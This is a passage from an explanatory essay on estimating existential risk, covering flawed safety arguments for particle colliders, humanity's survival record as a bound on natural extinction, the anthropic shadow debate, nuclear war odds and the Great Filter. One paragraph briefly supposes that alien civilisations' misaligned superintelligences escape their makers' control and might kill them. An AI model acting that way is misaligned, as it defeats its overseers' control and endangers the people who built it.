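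The scheme of Avin and colleagues, which classifies hazards by the critical systems they damage, how they spread and why prevention fails, might help researchers identify some of the hazards in the catch-all category. It could plausibly have led someone to nuclear winter. Once Luis and Walter Alvarez had suggested that dust from an impact blocked the sunlight and killed the dinosaurs, a researcher going through the combinations could have asked what else might put that much dust or smoke into the air. Mirror life would have been harder to find. It would damage living cells and ecosystems and spread by copying itself, as ordinary diseases do, so the researcher would already have had an example of that combination.

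Comparing two searches for hazards can give a rough idea of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, another lists 15, and 12 appear on both lists. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The two lists together contain 23, which leaves two undiscovered. But both teams would have read the same books and overlooked the same obscure possibilities, so the true number is likely to be higher. Neither team could list a hazard that depends on a discovery nobody has made. Even an exact count of the missing hazards would not measure how dangerous they are.

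MichaelA suggests improving institutional decision-making and researching which problems matter most, since both would help people identify and handle many different hazards, including ones nobody has described. This suggestion does not depend on a precise number.

### Known hazards that people wrongly judge safe

An expert can also describe a hazard correctly and then dismiss it because of a mistake. Bostrom's warning about hidden flaws in a safety analysis draws on *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), which gives the full probability as

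P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. In the paper's example, both probabilities in the second term are one in a thousand, which raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. The correction matters only when the reported risk is tiny. It might turn a risk of 10% into 10.001%.

One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. They break the chance that an argument is sound into three parts,

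P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T means that the underlying theory is adequate, M that the model built on it is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed at the level of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactive heating. For the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers understood the theory but left reactions involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

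Critics of particle colliders feared that collisions might trigger vacuum decay, create strange matter, or produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, many at much higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, a 1999 analysis used this kind of evidence to put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the published limit.

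The experts had overlooked a flaw in their safety argument. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw did not reveal any danger. The case supports assigning a substantial probability to an argument being flawed, P(not A), but it also suggests that the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), may be small.

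For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on acceptable harm. With 6.5 billion people alive, keeping the expected loss to 1,000 lives or fewer requires a risk below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety report were as low as one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They would not accept a bound that low without a separate argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the collider, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, the first term of the formula makes no practical difference, and any realistic estimate of the risk depends on the possibility of error.

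The second term depends on P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what value to give it. If it is one in ten, the reported risk of one in a billion becomes one in ten thousand, but if it is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion. Barnard raised the same difficulty about "something else", since "not A" means that the argument is wrong without specifying how. Many flaws would be harmless, such as the mistakes one critic found in how different versions of the 1999 analysis stated the risk. A sensible value for P(X | not A) therefore has to average over harmless and dangerous flaws, and it depends on how likely the disaster seemed before anyone made the safety argument.

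Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, extra uncertainty could just as well lower an estimate as raise it, but a reported risk of one in a billion has almost no room to go down. They also argue that their formula doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. Without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities balance. They allow for error in their own reasoning too. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported figure should stand, the estimate in their example is still about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report claimed.

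Additional arguments can make the guess less important. The safety study that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings in 2008 has three. The first is that any black holes the collider made would quickly evaporate. The second is that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped, and survived, similar black holes made by cosmic rays. The third is that black holes that neither evaporated nor stayed charged would either grow too slowly to matter or would long ago have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the same two physicists wrote all three, and a mistake about gravity could affect more than one of them, so the real chance is probably higher.

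## What humanity's survival so far shows

Any list of hazards may be incomplete, but our ancestors lived through every natural hazard of the past two hundred thousand years, including any that nobody has yet described. We can therefore use the length of that record to limit the total natural risk without studying asteroids or volcanoes at all. If the chance of extinction is q in every year, the chance of surviving T years is

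P(survival) = (1 − q)^T, or approximately e^(−qT).

Ord gave an example in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of ending the species in each century, its chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore very probably well below 1% a century.

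### The bound on natural extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated upper limits on the annual risk of extinction. They compared how probable humanity's survival would be at different extinction rates with how probable it would be at a baseline rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival would have been almost certain. The ratio of the two probabilities is called the relative likelihood. For 200,000 years of survival, it is about a tenth at an extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year and about a millionth at 1 in 14,000. The table shows how the upper limit falls if one counts from an earlier date.

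| Starting point | Years survived | Ceiling at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Ceiling at a relative likelihood of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

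Setting e^(−qT) to one tenth gives q = 2.3/T, and setting it to one in a million gives q = 13.8/T. Over a century, annual ceilings of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 come to about 0.7%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The lowest ceiling is the least secure for our own species, because it is based on the genus's survival for two million years, during which most of its species died out.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the annual risk is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 and likely to be below 1 in 87,000. The second ceiling has a relative likelihood of one in ten, but the chance that the true rate is above it also depends on what one believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 10%. Suppose someone thinks the rate is either 1 in 87,000 or practically zero. If she started with even odds, she should now give the higher rate about 9%. If she started 90% sure of the higher rate,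 she should still give it about 47%. Someone who instead started by treating every possible rate as equally plausible should give a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000.

The paper also checks the ceilings against evidence that doesn't depend on our survival. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the median span for hominins (humans and their extinct close relatives) is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every six million years. Eighteen mass extinctions have occurred in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million. All of these are consistent with an annual risk below 1 in 87,000.

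Volcanoes come closest to exceeding the bound. An older estimate puts eruptions of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 1.1 million years, but a newer estimate puts them at one every 17,000 years. The newer rate is well above 1 in 87,000 per year but slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' ceiling of 1 in 14,000, although they describe it as above that ceiling. Such eruptions would not necessarily cause extinction. At the newer rate, about twelve would have happened in 200,000 years. If each had had a one in six chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving them all.

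The largest eruption of the past two million years was Toba, in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it almost wiped out our species, but archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it. Most great apes also show no collapse in numbers at that time. The apes are particularly useful evidence because we could be here to study them even if they had come close to extinction.

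### The anthropic shadow

The flaw in the collider safety argument also applies to inferences from this record. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they may mistake luck for safety.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, illustrate the problem with an eruption like Toba. Imagine 1,000 planets with early humans, each with a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given million years. On 500 of them it doesn't happen. On the other 500 it does, and it kills everyone 90% of the time, which leaves people on 50. Of the 550 surviving populations, only 50, or about 9%, will find an eruption in their past. With P for the chance of an eruption and Q for the chance of surviving one,

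P(eruption in the past, given survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%.

If the survivors took 9% as the chance of an eruption, they would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as eruptions become deadlier. If eruptions always killed everyone, survivors would find none in their past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have destroyed us. They use "anthropic shadow" to mean the catastrophes so severe and recent that we could not have lived to discover them, such as the impact of a 100-kilometre asteroid within the past million years. The shadow matters most when we estimate risk from traces left on the Earth. It matters less for asteroids, because we can use telescopes to count the ones that haven't hit us.

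Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, looked for evidence that would be reliable even if humanity had survived by luck. For most ways of destroying a planet, they checked whether it had happened to other bodies. Astronomers would still detect Mars's gravity if it had become a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and no planet from Mercury to Neptune has become either in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay needs a different argument because its bubble would expand at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

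Tegmark and Bostrom based their limit on the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on those older planets, because they would have appeared sooner, leaving less time for their planets to be destroyed first. If planets were destroyed once per billion years on average, one that formed two billion years before the Earth would have been about seven times as likely to last until its inhabitants reached our stage. Combining this reasoning with a model of when planets form, Tegmark and Bostrom excluded average intervals shorter than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and shorter than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. In round numbers, a habitable planet faces at most one sterilising event per billion years on average.

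*Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, a reply to the short version of the argument in *Nature*, argues that the reasoning makes a fundamental error by assuming that a catastrophe can spoil a region of space before its planets form, which most of the proposed catastrophes would not do. Hostile robots, for instance, would more plausibly colonise existing planets than wait in case a habitable one formed. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would destroy a region permanently. Their limit also covers only events that permanently sterilise a planet, so it excludes an asteroid that killed every human but spared the bacteria.

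Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined selection effects in the human record. A species has to survive for some time before its members can date fossils and calculate extinction rates, so perhaps some of our 200,000 years were bound to pass without extinction. They first supposed that this ability arises by chance, with the same probability every year. Even if it normally takes billions of years, the ceiling on annual extinction risk rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. If extinction usually comes within a thousand years, the species that develop science in time must do so within about a thousand years too. Their scientists would look back on a much shorter history than ours.

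The correction becomes large if science always takes almost exactly 200,000 years to develop, because every scientist would then find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible, since some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere. They add that at an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, surviving for 200,000 years would be extremely unlikely. (They give the odds as one in 200 million, but their formula gives about one in 500 million.) Anyone who accepts such an unlikely event should also allow some chance that science could have developed early.

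### Thomas's case against the shadow

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that we don't need any of these corrections. An earlier forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also opposed them, though with extreme uncertainty. Thomas agrees that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest, but adds that survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel out.

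For example, suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. We have survived eleven periods and find one eruption in the record, which is about what survivors should expect if the chance is 1 in 2. Given that we survived, this record is about four times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower. However, surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as probable at the lower rate. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same as getting one head in eleven tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Thomas thinks that people who worry about the shadow consider how probable the record is given survival, but neglect how probable survival is at each rate.

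Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars. Jill would still be alive if an eruption had destroyed all life on Earth, so no selection effect distorts her evidence, and she can estimate the rate of such eruptions in the ordinary way. Jack can know everything she knows about the history of both planets. Their knowledge differs only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should give either of them evidence about volcanoes.

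On this view, the original upper limits hold even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop. We had to discover that humans need that long, and this discovery, together with our existence, implies that our ancestors survived that long. For vacuum decay, the simple method gives a minimum average interval of 4.5 billion years, compared with Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion at the same confidence level.

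Thomas and his opponents disagree about whether to treat the existence of observers as given or as part of the evidence. He compares two studies of people who eat a Mediterranean diet. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians, their long lives show nothing about the diet, because the researcher would have found centenarians anyway. If the researcher chose ten people at random when they were young and all of them reached a hundred, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat humanity's record like the first study, by assuming from the start that observers exist. Thomas thinks this ignores evidence, since a dangerous world would have been less likely to produce observers on this planet.

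Thomas's argument also depends on when one should match one's beliefs to known chances. He thinks a person in ordinary circumstances should give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, even when the result will affect how many people ever live. Someone else might instead apply that rule to an imaginary person who doesn't yet know who they are. Learning their identity would then favour worlds with fewer people, so an eruption that ends history early would seem more likely than its known chance. Thomas admits that his choice is controversial, and it is part of a wider dispute over rival rules for reasoning about observers. Ord acknowledged in the podcast interview that some theories in this area would challenge claims in his book.

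The dispute makes little practical difference to estimates of the natural extinction rate. Even on the approach Thomas rejects, the upper bounds rise by less than a factor of two if science can develop by chance in a single step. To reject these bounds, one would have to take observers as given and be nearly certain that they could not have appeared much earlier.

### New technologies and the years since 1945

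Humanity's survival so far puts an upper limit only on risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it puts no upper limit on the risk from new technologies such as engineered viruses.

The record is more useful for old hazards that modern life has made worse. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year now, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions must have multiplied the earlier risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 using the lowest upper limit on that risk. The present risk could be that high, but anyone who claims it is has to explain the increase, for example through air travel.

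They conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones. The survival record limits only the natural risk, so for the human-made risk they use President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, odds of one in three would mean a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in 1962 alone, more than four times the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 for natural risk. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year.

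Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The table shows how much less we can learn from eighty years without a disaster than from 200,000.

| Annual chance of the disaster | Chance of 80 years without it | Chance of 200,000 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.02% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 87,000 | 99.9% | 10% |

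If we rule out any annual risk that would have given less than a one-in-ten chance of eighty years without nuclear war, we exclude only risks above about 2.8%. A risk of 2.8% a year would make a nuclear war within a century about 94% likely, so the record is consistent with risks that most people would find alarming. The record is also evidence only about the average risk over the period, which may have included a few very dangerous weeks.

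To estimate the annual chance of something that has never happened, Baum uses a statistical formula, 1/(3n), where n is the number of years that have passed without it. The formula gives about 0.4% a year for nuclear weapons, based on the 77 years after 1945, and about 0.0002% a year for natural hazards, based on 200,000 years. These estimates differ only because the records differ in length, and the formula would also give 0.4% for any other technology that dates from 1945, such as the microwave oven.

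How much decades without a nuclear war should change an estimate of the risk depends on the initial estimate. The blogger Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines someone who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident. The juggler's survival is evidence of safety, but not enough to outweigh the obvious reasons to expect an injury. Dynomight thinks that 62 years without a nuclear war should likewise lower our estimate of the annual risk modestly. Someone who initially gave equal weight to annual risks of 1% and 0.1% should lower her average estimate from 0.55% to about 0.39% after eighty years without a war. If she had also given equal weight to 10%, her average would fall from 3.7% to about 0.4%.

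The forum post *nuclear war anthropics* raises the possibility that selection effects have hidden the danger of nuclear war. The estimated chance of war in each known close call may seem reasonable on its own, yet together these chances can make the long peace look remarkably lucky. Perhaps we see such a history only because people in less lucky ones are dead. But this explanation requires nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. If populations survived nine nuclear wars out of ten, a war with a 50% chance of happening would still appear in the past of about 47% of surviving populations, so the distortion would be tiny. A simpler explanation is that people overestimate how close some of the incidents came to war.

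The list of close calls is also incomplete. A reader commenting on *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that the United States generally declassifies documents after 25 years, but other nuclear powers are less open. Even when the documents are public, somebody has to recognise a close call in them. Further discoveries could therefore make the peaceful decades look luckier than they do now.

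### Early humans and modern civilisation

Baum accepts that our long history makes frequent, unsurvivable natural hazards unlikely, but not that it shows much about the risk of collapse today. For most of our history people lived in small, scattered groups, and a breakdown in long-distance trade would have done them little harm. He imagines a future population with no subsistence farmers, facing a collapse that only subsistence farmers could survive. No civilisation has lived through the return of an ice age, although humans have lived through one or two full cycles of ice ages and warm periods.

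Ord thinks that, if anything, humans have become harder to wipe out. They spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years only in Africa, where a change in one continent's climate might have killed them all. They now live on many continents and grow many kinds of crops. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, to cause extinction a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across these varied environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

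Ord's reply is strong for extinction but much weaker for the collapse of civilisation. A worldwide trading network can help people through a local famine, but it also lets the failure of a few harvests or ports affect everyone. Civilisation in any form has existed for only about 10,000 years. With that figure, the formula gives a ceiling of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or a little over 2% a century, at a relative likelihood of one in ten. Even this ceiling may be too low, because for most of those 10,000 years civilisations were separate enough for one to fall without bringing down the others.

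## What the absence of visible alien civilisations shows

Humanity's survival record covers one species and stops at the present. Civilisations on other planets might supply a larger sample, including some more advanced than ours, but nobody has found any. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch, "Where are they?" The galaxy's great age deepens this puzzle, now known as the Fermi paradox. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, calculated that self-copying probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years at a tenth of the speed of light, or in about twenty million years at a hundredth. Many planets are billions of years older than the Earth, so any inhabitants would have had plenty of time to send probes across the galaxy.

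### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) used the absence of visible alien civilisations to reason about humanity's future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that fills space: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilisation like ours, and an explosive expansion between the stars. Nothing we can see has completed all nine, so at least one of the plausible accounts from biologists, astronomers and economists of why each step should be fairly easy must be wrong. The Great Filter is his name for whatever makes the whole path so improbable. Our ancestors have already passed most of the filter if it lies mainly in the biological steps, but we should fear for our future if much of it lies between our stage and the expansion.

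Let N be the number of other suitable planets, a the chance that one of them reaches our stage, and b the chance that a civilisation at our stage becomes visible across space. The expected number of visible civilisations is N × a × b, and if the planets are independent of one another,

P(silence) ≈ e^(−Nab).

The probability of seeing no alien civilisations is 37% if Nab, the expected number of visible ones, is 1, about 5% if it is 3, and about one in 22,000 if it is 10. The fact that we see none therefore suggests that Nab is not much above 1.

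Suppose N, the number of planets considered, is 10 billion. Let a be the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and b the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible. If a is one in 10 billion, we should expect only about one other planet to have reached our stage, and b could be anything up to 1. If a is one in 10,000, about a million planets have reached our stage, and b must be around one in a million or less. The absence of visible civilisations limits only the product of a and b, so anyone who thinks evolution produces civilisations easily must also think they almost never become visible.

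The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, so if one in a hundred has a suitable planet, N is 10²⁰. This is the relevant N if a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Even if a is one in 10 billion, 10 billion planets would then have reached our stage, and b would have to be about one in 10 billion. Hanson warns that a filter strong enough to leave one civilisation per galaxy would still not explain why nobody has arrived from another galaxy.

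A low b does not necessarily mean extinction. Civilisations might survive for a very long time but stay at home, or spread without changing anything we could detect. (If we live in a simulation, the operators may simply have left the other civilisations out.)

Hanson thinks the biological steps could be hard enough to explain the absence of visible civilisations, and he explains why the Earth's history cannot settle the question. If you had one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, you would almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where you succeeded, the three hardest locks would each take between 0.20 and 0.24 hours on average, even though one of them is a hundred times as hard as another. Similarly, life may have appeared soon after the Earth cooled even if its origin is extremely improbable, because observers exist only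 on planets where it happened in time.

Hanson found evidence of about seven to nine hard steps in the fossil record. Adding the right kind of planet at the start and humanity's avoidance of self-destruction at the end gives up to eleven. If an average of one in a hundred candidates passes each of the eleven steps, one in 10²² completes the path, which matches the number of stars. Under this even division, humanity has only a 1% chance of passing the last step, though Hanson thought most of the filter was probably biological.

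### Why finding life would be bad news

Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. If life began independently on two planets in one solar system, it must have begun on millions of planets in the galaxy, so the difficulty of starting life cannot explain why we see no alien civilisations. The filter that prevents them would have to come later, and is possibly still ahead of us.

Suppose someone believes that one step accounts for nearly all of the filter. She gives a 60% chance that it is the origin of life, 25% that it is the development of complex cells and animals, 5% that it is intelligence, and 10% that it still lies ahead. Finding bacteria on Mars that evolved independently of life on Earth would rule out the origin of life, and her estimate for a filter ahead of us would rise from 10% to 25%. Finding the skeleton of an independently evolved mammal would also rule out the development of complex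 cells and animals, raising her estimate to 67%. Bostrom says for this reason that a more complex fossil would be worse news.

This argument works only if the fossilised organisms arose independently of life on Earth. If microbes had travelled between the two planets on a rock, life would still have originated only once, and her original figures could stand.

A radio signal from another civilisation would be worse news than finding bacteria, since it would show that life elsewhere can reach our own stage. Hanson adds that the nearer the source, the worse the news, because a nearby civilisation suggests that there are many. By the same argument, each search that finds nothing is mildly encouraging. In *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (Hanson, 2021), he makes an exception for a civilisation large enough to be visible on astronomical scales, because finding one would show that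 life had developed all the way to that scale.

### The search in 2025 and 2026

The best candidate so far for evidence of life beyond Earth comes from Mars. In July 2024 NASA's Perseverance rover drilled a sample, named Sapphire Canyon, from a mudstone in a river valley that once fed a lake in Jezero Crater. The rock has small dark nodules and pale spots with dark rims. Stony Brook Medicine's *Martian Mudstone Evidence from the Perseverance Rover Is a Potential Biosignature* (2025) describes both as potential biosignatures, meaning features that may have a biological origin but need more study. On Earth, similar spots often occur with fossil microbes.

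The rover team published its analysis in *Nature* in September 2025. Smithsonian Magazine reported that NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, told journalists "we can't find another explanation", but also that the findings did not confirm life. Stahl (2025), in *NASA*, an article for the Planetary Society, more cautiously called the rock perhaps the most compelling hint yet and noted that other explanations remained.

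In June 2026 researchers reported large, complex carbon molecules in two rocks from the same area, including the one with the spots. The molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry (Inyama, 2026, *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*). The geologist Ashley Murphy said that microbial mats and coal contain carbon of this type, but so do meteorites and rocks altered by hot water (TRT Haber, *Perseverance Mars kayalarında karmaşık organik bileşikler tespit etti*).

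Perseverance cannot distinguish between these origins, and the sample is still on Mars. Exame's *Nasa encontra possível pista de vida em Marte* (2026) reports that the estimated cost of bringing the samples back had reached $11 billion, that they might not arrive until around 2040, and that NASA's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended the programme. Laboratories on Earth might not be able to identify the origin either. Even if they found that microbes had made the spots, the Great Filter argument would still require evidence that those microbes were unrelated to life on Earth.

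Life around another star would be much harder to explain by a shared origin. In April 2025 a team led by the Cambridge astronomer Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulphide, or a closely related molecule, in the atmosphere of K2-18 b, a planet about 124 light years away. On Earth, living things produce nearly all of this gas. Other astronomers reanalysed the telescope data and found no convincing evidence of either molecule. Dimethyl sulphide has also been found on a comet, so even a firm detection would not prove that there is life on K2-18 b.

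Nobody has yet established that life began anywhere else, so the woman in the example has no reason to move far from her original 10%.

### Which hazards could be a late filter

To explain the silence, a hazard has to strike nearly every civilisation and leave no visible successor. Very few hazards can do both. If a million civilisations reached our stage, a disaster that destroyed 99% of them would leave 10,000, any one of which could fill the galaxy. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are therefore poor candidates, as they were in the simulation argument. Any collapse that a civilisation recovers from is also a poor candidate. Bostrom points out that a civilisation could fail a thousand times and still have reached us hundreds of millions of years ago.

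A nuclear war would leave no visible civilisation if it killed everyone or stopped the survivors from ever rebuilding, but it is much less clear why nearly every civilisation would fight one. Some species might unite under one government before they discovered nuclear fission, and others might be less aggressive or less evenly matched. Hanson thought it possible but unlikely that only one world in a million avoids both nuclear war and ecological disaster. The war would also have to come early, since it could hardly destroy a civilisation that had settled several planets.

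A moderate danger can become a filter if civilisations remain exposed to it long enough. At a 10% risk of extinction per century, the chance of surviving falls to one in a million after about 131 centuries. Nuclear war could be such a danger, but a civilisation that spread into space within a few centuries would escape it.

Engineered pathogens come closer to explaining why we see no alien civilisations. A virus builds nothing that astronomers could see, and any civilisation that studies its own biology for long enough might learn to make one. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, it might not require a rich state. But the danger depends on the species. Some might live in scattered groups that rarely meet, have better defences against disease, or move into machines before anyone made the pathogen. For engineered pathogens to be the filter, almost every civilisation would have to lack such protections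 or find that they failed.

Expanding misaligned superintelligences, meaning ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend, could easily be common. If every advanced civilisation eventually builds thinking machines, and controlling them is very hard, most might lose control. But Bostrom's calculating machine, for example, could use the matter around other stars once it had used up the solar system. Such machines would be as visible as any other colonists, so they count towards b. If a million civilisations have reached our stage, the silence suggests that no more than about one in a million produced such a machine, whether because such machines are hard to build or because something else usually destroys their makers first. If hardly any civilisations have reached our stage, there was nobody else to build one, and the silence provides no evidence about how dangerous one would be to us.

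This conclusion assumes that we could see the machines. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry might spread with a much weaker signature than astronomers usually look for. If so, the silence is evidence only against conspicuous expansion. A superintelligence might also kill its makers and then not expand. This could be the filter only if it happened almost every time, even though machines with many different goals would benefit from more resources.

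A civilisation that stagnates permanently never becomes visible. A world dictatorship is an unlikely cause, since it would have to arise on nearly every planet and last for millions of years without a successful revolt. A physical obstacle, however, would affect every civilisation. Hanson considers whether travel between stars is far harder than it looks, perhaps because interstellar space is more hostile than we realise. He concludes that we would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

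None of the familiar hazards comfortably meets both requirements. Bostrom's preferred candidate is a technology, possibly one that nobody has described, that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers. Knowing about the danger may not help much. Carl Shulman, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Great Filter*, argues that a late filter must also have stopped civilisations that knew about it and took precautions. Any plan that occurs readily to us has probably occurred to them, so we could expect it to work only if we had reason to think that we were highly unusual in adopting it.

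### Uncertainty about how common life is

The usual way to estimate the number of alien civilisations is the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy = R\* × fₚ × nₑ × fₗ × fᵢ × f꜀ × L.

Here R\* is the number of stars that form each year, fₚ the fraction with planets, nₑ the number of habitable planets in each such system, fₗ the fraction of those on which life appears, fᵢ the fraction of these that develop intelligence, f꜀ the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and L the number of years they remain detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each of these. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that doing so creates the paradox.

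"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the mistake of using a single estimate for each uncertain factor. In its example, the fraction of stars with a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to the middle value of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. But several factors might be very small at once, and when the calculation uses the whole range for each factor, 21% of galaxies are empty.

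For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor a range based on current science. Most ranges cover a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the range for how often chemistry produces life covers hundreds, because nobody knows the rate. The resulting average is 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median is 0.32, because a minority of optimistic combinations dominates the average. Before accounting for the silence, they found a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The table shows how these figures change under different interpretations of what astronomers have failed to find.

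| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 stars examined | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

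The failure to detect radio signals hardly changes the estimates, because astronomers have examined so few stars. The absence of alien settlers changes them much more, mostly by lowering the estimate of how often life begins (fₗ). The median for fₗ falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median for L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, falls by less than half. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

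This result depends on how much uncertainty they assign to the past and to the future. They let f꜀, the chance of becoming detectable, range only from 1% to 100%, which excludes a one-in-a-million chance, although L does allow for civilisations that last only a century. They acknowledge that their conclusion could change if f꜀ were radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank below seven orders of magnitude. A confirmed second origin of life would remove much of that uncertainty, so their reassurance depends on our present ignorance of biology. In 2002 Bostrom reached a similar view without the calculation. He thought that evolutionary history was consistent with a filter behind us, and that the argument could therefore offer at most subtle hints about our prospects.

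### Civilisations we could not yet see

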